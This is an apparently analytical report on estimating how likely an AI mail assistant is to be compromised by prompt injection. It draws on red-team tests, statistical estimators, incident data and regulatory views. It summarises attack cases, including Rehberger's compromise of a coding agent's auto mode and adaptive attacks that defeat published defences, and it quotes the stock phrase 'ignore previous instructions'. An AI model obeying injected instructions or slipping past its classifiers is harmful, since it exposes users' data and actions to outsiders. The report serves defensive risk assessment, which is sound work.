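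Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who follows prompt injection closely, first described the attack on his blog as a prompt injection. Three days later he agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic one, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. On that reading, the attack is outside the class that Trajectory Labs tested, but it is still a compromise, since an outsider gained control of what the user's computer did. A buyer who took the zero as evidence about compromise in general would have been wrong even if the estimate for prompt injection was right. Willison also points out that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command. A count of successful attacks would not reveal this kind of failure.

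According to Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed, that it offers auto mode for convenience, and that its "best-effort classifier" doesn't guarantee security. His is the only account of this reply, and The Next Web says that Anthropic did not respond when The Register asked for comment. The reply fits what Anthropic had already published. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an earlier post, warned that the classifier might allow some risky actions and recommended isolated environments. The August announcement said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

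Rehberger also thinks the classifier is not a security boundary, and recommends running agents in isolation with restricted network access. The disagreement is over how much the zero should reassure a reader. If the provider itself considers a safeguard best-effort, a buyer should not treat the bound from one test as the likelihood of compromise.

### Attackers who adapt

Rehberger's result fits a pattern of defences doing worse against attacks that their tests did not contain. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero. The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences worked at all, so their rates don't show how often ordinary attackers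 would succeed. Attacks on Opus 5 with Anthropic's probes on also succeeded far more often when the newer version of Shade replaced the older one.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect exceptions. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the measures that block undesirable prompts, and proves that no finite set of them withstands every adversarial prompt. The likelihood of compromise for a system that relies on guardrails therefore can't be exactly zero, but it could still be one in a billion, because the proof doesn't show how to find a successful prompt or how long the search would take. In an announcement by NIST, the US standards institute where he works, Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, regular updates and preparation for a quick recovery, with the aim of making a new attack cost more than attackers can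 afford.

### Attacks held out from the provider

A provider can partly correct for untested attacks by having someone else write attacks that its engineers never see. Anthropic did this for auto mode in a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to see which the classifier would miss. It then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

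Apollo tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic concludes that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Apollo shared. The held-out set supports this, but the 7% figure also includes attacks Anthropic had worked on. If the held-out set also started at 12%, the classifier missed about 8% of it afterwards (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks, so a reader can't calculate an uncertainty interval.

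The held-out attacks were new to Anthropic, but Apollo wrote both these and the shared ones, probably with similar ideas and tools. The results therefore show how well the classifier handles more attacks of the kind Apollo writes. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were designed to find failures. Trajectory Labs had also withheld its 72 scenarios from Anthropic, but the results of that test gave no warning of Rehberger's attack.

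A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the mail assistant's provider adjusts its filter after each test and keeps the version that scores best, the filter gradually overfits to the hidden attacks, even if no engineer reads them. After a few rounds, the provider needs a new set.

### Counting weaknesses that nobody has found

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many attacks both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist marks and releases one catch, then takes a second. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

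Suppose that one team finds 12 weaknesses in the mail assistant and another finds ten, and that six are on both lists (invented figures). The first team found six of the second team's ten, so it seems to find about 60% of all weaknesses. The estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

where n₁ and n₂ are the two teams' counts and m is the overlap. The teams found 16 different weaknesses between them, so about four remain. With counts this small, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 16 to 25, which means that anywhere from none to nine remain.

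The estimate also depends on what counts as the same weakness. If both teams hid instructions in a calendar invitation but worded them differently, someone has to decide whether that is one weakness or two. If only four of the six matches are genuine, the estimate of unfound weaknesses rises from 4 to 12.

The method assumes that one team finding a weakness doesn't change the chance that the other team finds it. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones. An experiment in Anthropic's August announcement, for which the true total is known, shows the effect. The company had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject a coding agent's actions, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, auto mode caught 937, and both caught the same 137.

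If we didn't know the total, capture-recapture would put it at 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. The testers and auto mode together caught 943, so we would conclude that both had missed about 35 commands, when the true number was 110. The estimate is too low because the commands that testers caught were also easier for auto mode to catch. It caught 96% of them but only 88% of the rest.

Two security teams with the same training and tools are likely to make the same errors. If they divide the work, with one testing invoices and the other calendar invitations, the overlap between their findings will be artificially small and the estimate too high. The estimate also leaves out any kind of weakness that neither team is able to find. The mail assistant's provider should therefore choose teams with different backgrounds, let both attack the whole system, and treat the estimate as a probable minimum.

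### The rate at which new kinds appear

A provider with a single stream of reports, such as a bug bounty, can use the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of finds

Suppose a bounty for the mail assistant has produced 50 working attacks of 18 kinds, nine of which appeared only once (these numbers are also invented). The chance that the next working attack is of a new kind is then about 9/50, or 18%. If only five kinds have appeared exactly once after 100 attacks, the chance has fallen to about 5%.

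The firm can use this to adjust its estimate. If known kinds of attack give a campaign a 5% chance of success, and 18% of successful attacks are of new kinds, the total chance is 0.05 / 0.82, or 6.1%. This is well below the 10.5% calculated earlier, because that figure was based on the assumption that new kinds of attack work far better than known ones.

The adjustment works only if the bounty hunters look for the same things as the firm's attackers. Bounty rules can also distort the count. Many programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, which discourages duplicates, and a provider that fixes each flaw immediately prevents anyone from finding it again. Both practices make kinds of flaw look rarer than they are, which pushes the estimate up. A provider can avoid this by recording duplicates and keeping an unrepaired copy of the system for testing.

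A falling rate of new finds can also rise suddenly. When somebody publishes a new technique, or the assistant gains a new tool, testers who had been finding similar attacks may start finding varied ones again. The provider should then start a new count, because the old one describes a search that was finding mostly repeats.

### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the version that the testers attacked. For auto mode, that was version 2.1.205 of Claude Code. A new model, filter, tool or permission can improve or worsen the result. In the Apollo exercise, the new classifier was better overall but let through about 2% of the attacks that the old one had stopped.

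Repeating the old test is the easiest check after an update, but it can miss a new weakness. Suppose an update makes the mail assistant vulnerable in 2% of the scenarios it used to withstand. The provider's test has 57 such scenarios, so repeating it would reveal no new failures about 32% of the time.

The three scenarios in which attacks succeeded are even less informative after an update. The provider's engineers know about these attacks and have presumably fixed the weaknesses behind them, so if the attacks now fail, that shows the fixes work but not that the assistant resists similar attacks. A useful retest therefore combines the old scenarios, to check whether the update removed any protection, with new ones the engineers have never seen. A published attack on a similar product is also a reason to retest, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

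### The sceptical position

Some security researchers doubt that better testing will ever produce a usable figure. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry focused on penetration testing and one common type of programming error. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called it a good report in his post *On AI Security* (2026).

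The institute's first premise is that benchmarks fail even at measuring what AI can do, because publication often contaminates them and they tend to measure narrow performance. It cites research from Berkeley in which eight prominent benchmarks for agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. This is a good reason to distrust a high score on a public collection of attacks, but a weaker objection to private scenarios, and weaker still to a red team that writes new attacks for each product.

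The second premise is that security is an emergent property, meaning it belongs to the whole system and not to any one part. A score for the model therefore can't show whether a product built on it is secure. Rehberger's attack supports this, because it succeeded without the model obeying a hostile instruction. Testers can attack the complete product instead, but each firm connects it to different files and tools, so a result for one firm may not hold for another.

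The last premise comes from the history of software security. Over 30 years, the field moved from testing programs from the outside to examining their code and design, and then to setting standards for how they are built, but it never produced a meter for security. In *No Security Meter for AI*, the abstract of a November talk, McGraw (2026) expects a similar development to work for AI and recommends managing risk through good assurance processes in the meantime. But a buyer can't learn from a good process how often attackers succeed, and showing that one process prevents more compromises than another still requires counting compromises.

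An older criticism concerns the calculations themselves. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 that used economics, reliability theory and other fields to put numbers on security. Most of the methods had never been properly checked against data from real operations, and many of their assumptions came from other fields without evidence that they held in security. Verendel calls the hypothesis "weak" because it lacks support, not because it has been refuted. The criticism applies to several assumptions in the mail assistant's calculation, including that attempts are independent and that success rates follow a Beta distribution. A good fit to test results doesn't show that these assumptions predict real compromises.

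The most fundamental objection is that a successful attack proves a system is insecure, but no observation can prove a system is secure. Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, quotes this argument from a paper by Cormac Herley. One breach can therefore refute the claim that a protection is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that it is necessary, because that would take a system known to be secure without it.

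Suppose a consultant tells the firm that a person must approve every message the mail assistant sends. Even if the firm ran without approvals for ten years without a compromise, the consultant could still say it had been lucky. Herley concludes that new information can add protections but never remove them, and that choosing between protections amounts to comparing assumptions.

### What a conditional estimate can do

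These arguments are strongest against the unconditional claim that a system is secure. *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a Shostack + Friends blog post replying to Verendel, compares security with health, which nobody can measure as a whole, although doctors measure many useful aspects of it. The corresponding claim about the mail assistant is that if attackers use methods like those in the test, with ten attempts each, they will succeed in about 5% of scenarios.

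New data can refute that claim. With the uniform prior and three successes in 60 scenarios, the probability that attacks succeed in nine or fewer of another 60 scenarios is about 96%. If they succeeded in 15, the provider would have to withdraw either the estimate or the assumption that the two sets of scenarios were alike. Jonsson and Olovsson's data on student attackers are an early real example. The mean time to a breach was about four hours, according to the *Conference Report* on a 1996 meeting. If breach times follow the exponential pattern, about 22% of breaches should take less than an hour, and a second group of students could have tested that prediction.

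Conditional estimates can also rank options, which partly answers Herley. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures support removing a protection, because they suggest that routine approval by users adds little once auto mode is on. They don't prove it, because the testers knew someone was evaluating them and weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than users with something to lose.

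A ranking may be correct even if the underlying rates are wrong. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* compares three processes for choosing cryptographic systems by the share of their choices that have known failures. According to the paper, the true failure rates could be much higher, but the differences between the three processes are still statistically significant. Similarly, the gap in attack costs between the weakest and strongest models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is so large that a moderate error in the costs would not close it.

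A new kind of attack can reverse the ranking of two systems if it works much better on one than on the other. This happened with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 when the newer version of Shade replaced the older one. Testers can't learn this in advance by repeating a test, because the repeat uses the same kinds of attack. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) cites the computer scientist Fred Schneider's call for laws of security that hold across technologies and attacks. With such laws, a tester could predict the outcome of an attack that nobody has tried, which a success rate doesn't allow.

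A second test can confirm the first, but only records of real compromises can show that test results predict them. According to Flater's NIST paper, *Bad security metrics*, it is generally acknowledged that few security metrics predict as well as their uses require. Verendel writes in *Some Problems in Quantified Security* that people don't always handle quantitative information rationally, so even a valid figure can lead to a bad decision.

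The firm therefore has to judge how many attackers will use a new attack. If new attacks work 60% of the time, the chance that a campaign against the mail assistant succeeds is 5% if no attacker has one and about 19% if a quarter of them do (all invented figures). The firm should use this range in its later calculations and see which decisions depend on it. If it would keep the payroll out of the assistant's reach at both 5% and 19%, it can make that decision without knowing how common new attacks will be.

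## From success per campaign to likelihood over a year

A campaign of ten emails has about a 5% chance of getting the mail assistant to follow its instructions, as long as the attacker uses methods like those in the provider's test. To turn this into a likelihood for the year, the firm needs two more numbers. One is L, the number of campaigns it expects in a year. The other is c, the chance that its other defences fail to stop a campaign that the assistant falls for. With p for the success per campaign, the likelihood of at least one compromise is

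1 − exp(−L × p × c)

The product L × p × c is the expected number of compromises in a year. If campaigns arrive independently, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with this average, and the chance of a year with no compromises is exp(−L × p × c).

Suppose the firm expects 40 campaigns a year and its other defences fail 30% of the time (both figures are invented). The expected number of compromises is 40 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.6, and the likelihood of at least one is 45%. The likelihood is lower than 60% because some years would have two or more compromises.

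The 45% depends heavily on its inputs. The test results are consistent with a p from 1% to 14%, and the firm might face ten campaigns a year or 200. In the table, c is 30% throughout.

| Campaigns a year | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 14% | 34% |
| 40 | 11% | 45% | 81% |
| 200 | 45% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The value of p must also match what the firm counts as a campaign. If attackers typically send 100 emails instead of ten, p is the 12% extrapolated earlier, and 40 campaigns a year give a likelihood of 76%. If a quarter of attackers have a new kind of attack, p is about 19% and the likelihood is 90%.

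### Campaigns that share a weakness

The formula assumes that the 40 campaigns are independent, but attackers buy the same tools and read the same blogs. Suppose that all 40 use the same scenario, chosen at random from the provider's test. If the 57 unbroken scenarios are immune, there is a 95% chance that the year passes without a compromise. In the other 5% of cases, most of the 40 campaigns get past the assistant and around ten also get past the other defences. The firm therefore has about a 5% chance of being compromised during the year, instead of an even chance, but the average number of compromises a year is nearly the same as before.

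The other defences may also respond the same way to all 40 campaigns. If the emails are identical, a mail filter will probably stop all of them or none, and the likelihood drops to 5% × 30%, or 1.5%.

Attackers who copy what works, by contrast, raise the likelihood of a compromise. In the scenario where the system did worst in the provider's test, an attacker who sends ten emails succeeds about 97% of the time. If all 40 attackers have learned of this attack from a break-in at another customer of the same provider, the likelihood over the year is above 99.9%. Even if only four of the 40 copy the attack and the rest succeed 5% of the time, the likelihood is 82%. If all 40 copy it but the provider fixes the weakness after a month, the likelihood is about 78%.

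There is some evidence that people copy prompt injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts. This doesn't show that people copy what works, because the instructions rarely worked. In tests, 13 models complied at most 8% of the time. But it suggests that people would copy a successful email.

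### Defences that fail together

The same problem affects c. Suppose the firm got 30% by multiplying two failure rates. Its mail filter misses half of all hostile emails, and the staff who approve outgoing messages miss 60% of the harmful ones (these figures are also invented). The product is correct only if staff are as good at spotting attacks that the filter missed as they are at spotting attacks it would have stopped.

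If staff miss every attack that the filter misses, 50% of attacks get past both defences. If their misses overlap as little as their miss rates allow, 10% do. The annual likelihood of compromise is then between 18% and 63%. The firm can't narrow this range by testing each defence separately, so it has to send the same attacks through the whole set-up and count how many succeed.

Failures usually overlap because attackers who are better at one step tend to be better at the other. Suppose one attacker in five is skilled, with a 20% chance of fooling the assistant and an 80% chance of getting past the other defences. For the rest, those chances are 1.25% and 17.5%. Averaged over all attackers, p is still 5% and c is still 30%, but the likelihood of compromise over the year is 74% instead of 45%. Most of the compromises come from the skilled attackers.

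Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is one of the few to measure how a human check and an automated one overlap. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier in auto mode caught 89%. Multiplying the two miss rates gives a predicted 9.5% of commands missed by both, and the actual figure was 10.4%. The prediction is close only because the testers caught so few commands that their failures hardly affect the total.

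A firm deciding whether to have people check commands after the classifier needs to know what share of the classifier's misses they would catch. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. Using their overall rate of 13.6% would make their contribution look more than twice as large as it was.

If the mail assistant's users check outgoing messages no better than this, the firm's estimate has to rise. The firm had assumed that users catch 40% of harmful messages. If they catch 13.6%, c becomes 43% and the annual likelihood 58%. If they catch 5%, the annual likelihood is 61%.

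The testers were reading computer commands in a study, not their own outgoing mail, so these catch rates may not apply to the firm. Anthropic also makes the classifier that did well in the comparison. But Anthropic's data from ordinary use support the idea that people approve routine requests without much thought. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A firm might therefore do better to ask staff about only a few important messages.

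A defence can also be missing altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with the coding agent start in a mode that skips permission requests. If a quarter of the firm's staff skipped the approval step, the share they were supposed to catch would fall from 40% to 30%, even if nobody overlooked anything.

### Records of real attacks

The number of campaigns, L, has the weakest evidence of the three inputs. Incident records mostly contain attacks that succeeded, so they are evidence about L × p × c rather than L.

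IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations surveyed had a breach targeting AI models or applications. A year earlier, the figure was 13%, and another 8% of organisations did not know whether they had had one (IBM, *13% of Organizations Reported Breaches of AI Models or Applications*, 2025). Taken at face value, a likelihood of 20% corresponds to about 0.22 compromises a year, roughly a third of the mail assistant's 0.6.

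According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, the survey for the 2026 report covers 602 organisations, all of which had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. If a third of all firms have a breach in a year (an invented share), then 20% of breached firms is about 7% of all firms. The survey also counts every AI system a firm has and every way of attacking it. In 2025, 97% of the organisations with a breach of an AI system had no access controls for AI, so some attackers may not have needed a technique as sophisticated as prompt injection. IBM's headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, measures attackers' use of AI, so it doesn't help with this estimate.

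Decoy systems, or honeypots, record attempts whether or not they would have succeeded. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes decoys that imitated servers running Ollama, a program for hosting open models, and logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Using this number for L would be a serious error, because SecurityWeek reports that a single campaign produced 80,469 of the sessions in 11 days. It probed more than 70 model addresses for misconfigurations that might give free access to commercial models. GreyNoise identified one other campaign, which it believes was probably run by security researchers or bug hunters. The 91,403 sessions therefore included only two identified campaigns, and perhaps only one was criminal.

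Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports similar findings for February to June 2026. Its decoys received tens of thousands of requests from hundreds of internet addresses. All of them were reconnaissance to find out whether a server was running and which models it offered, and none contained an exploit. Some of the senders may have returned later to attack, but the count doesn't show how many. Decoy servers also attract people who are looking for servers, so measuring attacks on mail assistants would require running decoy mailboxes and searching the incoming mail for hidden instructions.

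### What scans of the web have found

To measure how common prompt injections are on the public web, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages and found them on 9,676, or about eight pages in a million. The largest group tried to make the model produce garbage. Thousands of others told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, or tried to make automated visitors reveal themselves. Only 13 of the 15,387 injected instructions, on ten pages, sought to extract data, and nine of those 13 asked for the model's own standing instructions.

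If an agent opened 100,000 web pages a year at random, it would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening one of those ten pages. But attackers put their instructions where the victim's agent will read them, and with email they can choose a specific victim. The study also found its candidates by searching for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would miss an attacker who avoided them.

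In an April 2026 study, Google searched the same public archive of web pages and also found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and requests to keep AI systems away. It found a few attempts at data theft, but no significant number that used the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive leaves out most social media, and neither study covered email.

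These sources suggest that many people probed AI systems in 2025 and 2026 and many experimented with prompt injection, but the public record contains very few serious attempts to steal data through prompt injection. A firm can't tell from this evidence whether its own L is 4 or 400.

Providers are in a better position to count attacks, because they can see what their customers' agents read. The mail assistant's provider could count the hidden instructions its filter catches per million emails and break the count down by industry. But the figures providers publish often measure something else. According to Anthropic's announcement, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include an action blocked by the classifier, but blocked actions include the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic also re-graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user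 had not asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are useful evidence about the two modes, but they don't measure how often attacks occurred.

The firm can also check its own mail. Forty campaigns of ten emails each would be 400 hostile emails among 600,000, or one in 1,500. If the firm searched 4,500 randomly chosen emails for hidden instructions and found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 1,500 on the share of emails that contain them. That would be strong evidence against more than 40 such campaigns a year, provided that the search would detect hidden instructions.

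### EPSS and LEV

Attack frequencies for ordinary software have a much better basis. Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each flaw in the public CVE catalogue a probability that somebody will observe attackers exploiting it in the next 30 days. The scores come from a machine-learning model trained on the records of a few security companies that monitor attacks on their many customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits* dates the current version, the fourth, to March 2025.

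Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper published by NIST, combine these scores over a longer period. Their metric, LEV, estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are the EPSS scores at the start of each 30-day period since the flaw first received a score. If the last period is shorter, its score counts in proportion.

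Their example is a flaw in a WordPress plugin whose 20 scores are all between 0 and 0.16, but whose LEV is 0.70. The calculation is nearly the same as the annual formula. The scores add up to 1.15, the expected number of periods with an attack, and the annual formula then gives 1 − exp(−1.15), or 0.68.

LEV is a lower bound because EPSS deliberately leaves past exploitation out of its inputs. Mell and Spring argue that attackers are more likely to use a flaw again once they have used it, since they have a working tool and know it is worth using. Copying among the mail assistant's attackers has the same effect, and a formula that ignores either one gives too low a result.

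Nobody knows how accurate LEV is, because the data needed to test it are not public. Mell and Spring compare it with a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. At most 60% of the flaws on that list had an LEV above 10%. They don't consider this a failure of the metric, because most flaws in the catalogue have very low scores, and there are so many of them that they still account for a large share of actual attacks.

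The firm can use EPSS and LEV for the ordinary software around the assistant, such as its mail server. They don't cover the assistant's tendency to follow hidden instructions, because the catalogue lists flaws in particular versions of programs and this tendency isn't one. The scores also refer to exploitation anywhere in the world, so the firm would still have to estimate the chance that attackers target it.

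### Expert judgement

When records are this sparse, other industries with rare accidents ask experts for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this practice to AI. It breaks a risk down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage. Experts estimate each part separately, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and revise them.

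The method is meant for attackers who use AI to break into ordinary targets. The mail assistant's attackers break into an AI system and may not use AI themselves, so the firm can use the procedure but not the numbers. The method relies on experts partly because, according to the paper, reports of AI incidents are too scarce for solid statistics.

Expert judgement is weakest on quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine models of cyberattacks, and nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities of success. Language models playing the role of experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts, but often much lower quantities. Part of the reason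 is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

The firm with the mail assistant should expect the same pattern. Its experts may roughly agree that staff will miss half of the harmful messages, but still give estimates of L that differ by a factor of 20. The firm can make L easier to estimate by splitting it, as the methodology paper does, into the number of attackers who would want its files and the number of campaigns each would run in a year.

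Experts may also be better at spotting a wrong probability than a wrong quantity. In a small check for the methodology paper, the researchers falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging for p and c, though there was only one reviewer. It isn't evidence about L, because none of the falsified estimates were quantities.

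Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out a link between the inputs, since more people will try an attack the more often it succeeds. For the mail assistant, L and p would therefore rise together. If a published attack doubled both, the expected number of compromises would go from 0.6 to 2.4 and the likelihood from 45% to 91%. They also warn of errors that affect every estimate at once. If evaluators fail to bring out what a model can do, all the risks calculated from their results will be too low. A red team that attacks the mail assistant half-heartedly would likewise make the estimate for every scenario too low.

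### Carrying the uncertainty through

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a widely used method for quantifying cyber risk, uses the same quantities under different names. L is the "threat event frequency", p × c is the "vulnerability", and their product is the "loss event frequency". An analyst gives each quantity a range, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws one value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

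For the mail assistant, the firm might use these ranges:

- L has a 90% chance of lying between 10 and 200, with a median of about 45.
- p follows the distribution that results from a uniform prior and three successes in 60 scenarios, with a mean of 6.5%.
- c is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 50%.

Half of the simulated likelihoods are then above about 51%, and 90% lie between about 10% and 99%. Their average is 53%. If the firm has to give a single likelihood for the year, the average is the right one, because it accounts for the uncertainty about the three inputs.

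The simulation also shows that the firm would narrow the range more by counting hostile emails than by asking for a larger test. Even if the provider ran a test large enough to determine p exactly, the range would shrink only to about 12% to 97%. Knowing L exactly would narrow it to roughly 20% to 85%.

Like simple multiplication, a simulation that draws the three values separately ignores anything that makes them rise or fall together. The methodology paper addresses this by adding a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill. The program draws this cause first, then uses it to draw the chances for the individual steps. The paper also takes all the values in one run from the same expert, so that the program never combines one expert's estimate of many weak attackers with another's estimate of a few strong ones.

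### The FDA's objection

The US regulator, the FDA, rejects this kind of calculation for medical devices. Its non-binding guidance of February 2026 states that cybersecurity risks are hard to predict, and that manufacturers therefore can't quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling. The FDA asks them instead to assess exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness in the device or the system around it. It contrasts this approach with ordinary safety engineering, which uses probabilities. Before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case or justify a milder assessment. The guidance says manufacturers should assume, for example, that an attacker already controls the hospital's network.

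The evidence on L gives the FDA considerable support. A calculation that gives a range of 10% to 99% won't persuade a sceptic that modelling works. The FDA also expects exploitability to increase over a device's life, because a weakness that a tester can exploit today will become easier for attackers to exploit. A rate measured before launch doesn't include that increase.

Still, exploitability doesn't replace likelihood. The 2026 guidance refers manufacturers to older FDA guidance for devices already in use, which bases its assessment partly on "the likelihood of exploit". In the annual formula, exploitability corresponds to p and c, which a firm can test. Assuming the worst case means assuming that a capable attacker will certainly come. That makes sense for a pacemaker, where one successful attack could kill somebody, but a firm that assumed this for every weakness could never let an assistant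 read mail from outside the firm.

The firm can meet much of the objection by solving the formula for L, so that it doesn't have to predict the number of campaigns. Suppose it is willing to accept a 10% likelihood of compromise in a year. With p at 5% and c at 30%, it stays below that limit as long as it faces no more than

L = −ln(1 − 0.10) / (p × c) = 0.105 / 0.015

or about seven campaigns a year. Deciding whether there will be more than seven is much easier than estimating the number, and experts who disagree about whether it is 40 or 200 agree on the answer. If attackers have a copied email that works 97% of the time, the limit is about one campaign every three years.

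## Separate estimates for confidentiality, integrity and availability

The firm's 45% covers every kind of compromise, but how much harm each kind does depends on the buyer. One leak of client files could ruin a law firm, while a call centre loses money for every hour its assistant is down. Suppose two assistants both have a 45% likelihood of compromise over a year, but most compromises of the first leak files and most compromises of the second stop the service. The law firm should buy the second and the call centre the first, but neither can tell this from the 45% alone.

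Different attackers also target the three properties. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide to threats and defences, sorts attackers' goals into disclosing, deceiving and disrupting, which roughly match confidentiality, integrity and availability. On the web, disruption is far more common than theft. Almost none of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to extract data, while more than a third came from three templates for making a model produce random numbers, an error or endless repetition. Site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions in the public web archive on their own sites, and many of them presumably want to keep AI systems away from their pages.

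### Splitting the 0.6

The firm expects 0.6 compromises a year. Suppose 70% of them expose data, 40% alter data or actions, and 5% stop the service (all invented shares). Putting each share into the annual formula gives separate likelihoods for confidentiality, integrity and availability compromises.

| Property | Share of compromises | Expected number a year | Likelihood of at least one in a year |
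|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 70% | 0.42 | 34% |
| Integrity | 40% | 0.24 | 21% |
| Availability | 5% | 0.03 | 3% |

The three likelihoods add up to more than 45% for two reasons. First, some compromises break two properties, so the shares add up to 115%. For example, an email that makes the assistant forward a contract and then change the client's copy counts in both of the first two rows. Second, some years have more than one compromise. A year with a leak in March and an altered invoice in September also counts in both rows, but only once in the 45%. Because of such years, the likelihoods would add up to 52% even if no compromise broke two properties and the shares were 60%, 35% and 5%.

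The shares depend on what real attackers want and what the assistant can access. For example, if the assistant can read files but can't change or delete them, the integrity share should be lower. The firm can't take the shares from the provider's test, because the provider chose what the test attacks would target.

Splitting a test by property also leaves much less data for each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attacks succeeded in two of the provider's 40 scenarios aimed at leaks, one of the 15 aimed at alterations and none of the five aimed at stopping the service. The 95% interval for the success rate is then about 1% to 17% for leaks and 0.2% to 32% for alterations. For stopping the service, the 95% upper bound is 45%, so the test provides almost no evidence about availability.

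Public tests often combine the three properties in one rate. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan's contests cover data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unintended payments. The organisers have the information to report these separately. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from one contest. The attacks cover 41 kinds of harmful behaviour, so a tester could group a model's results by property. The number of attacks for each behaviour doesn't show how easily it occurs, because the researchers included at most nine for each combination of model and behaviour.

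### Leaks through the assistant's tools

Most of the mail assistant's 0.42 expected leaks would involve files that it opens while working. The OWASP AI Exchange lists three requirements for such a leak: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to sensitive data, and it has a way to send that data out. If the firm limits the assistant to internal recipients and blocks its other ways of sending data out, the expected number of leaks falls towards zero. The expected number of alterations hardly changes, because the assistant can alter a figure in an internal report without sending anything out.

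PromptArmor has published some of the most recent success rates for attacks on agents doing office tasks. They range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, with 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 (plus or minus 4.2 percentage points). A buyer whose tasks resemble those in the benchmark could use such a rate in the annual formula as the probability that an attempt succeeds. But each rate combines data theft with other kinds of attack, so a law firm can't tell whether the 10.0% consists mostly of leaks. If only a third of the test cases concerned leaks, the margin of error for leaks alone would be around seven points.

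### Training data and stolen models

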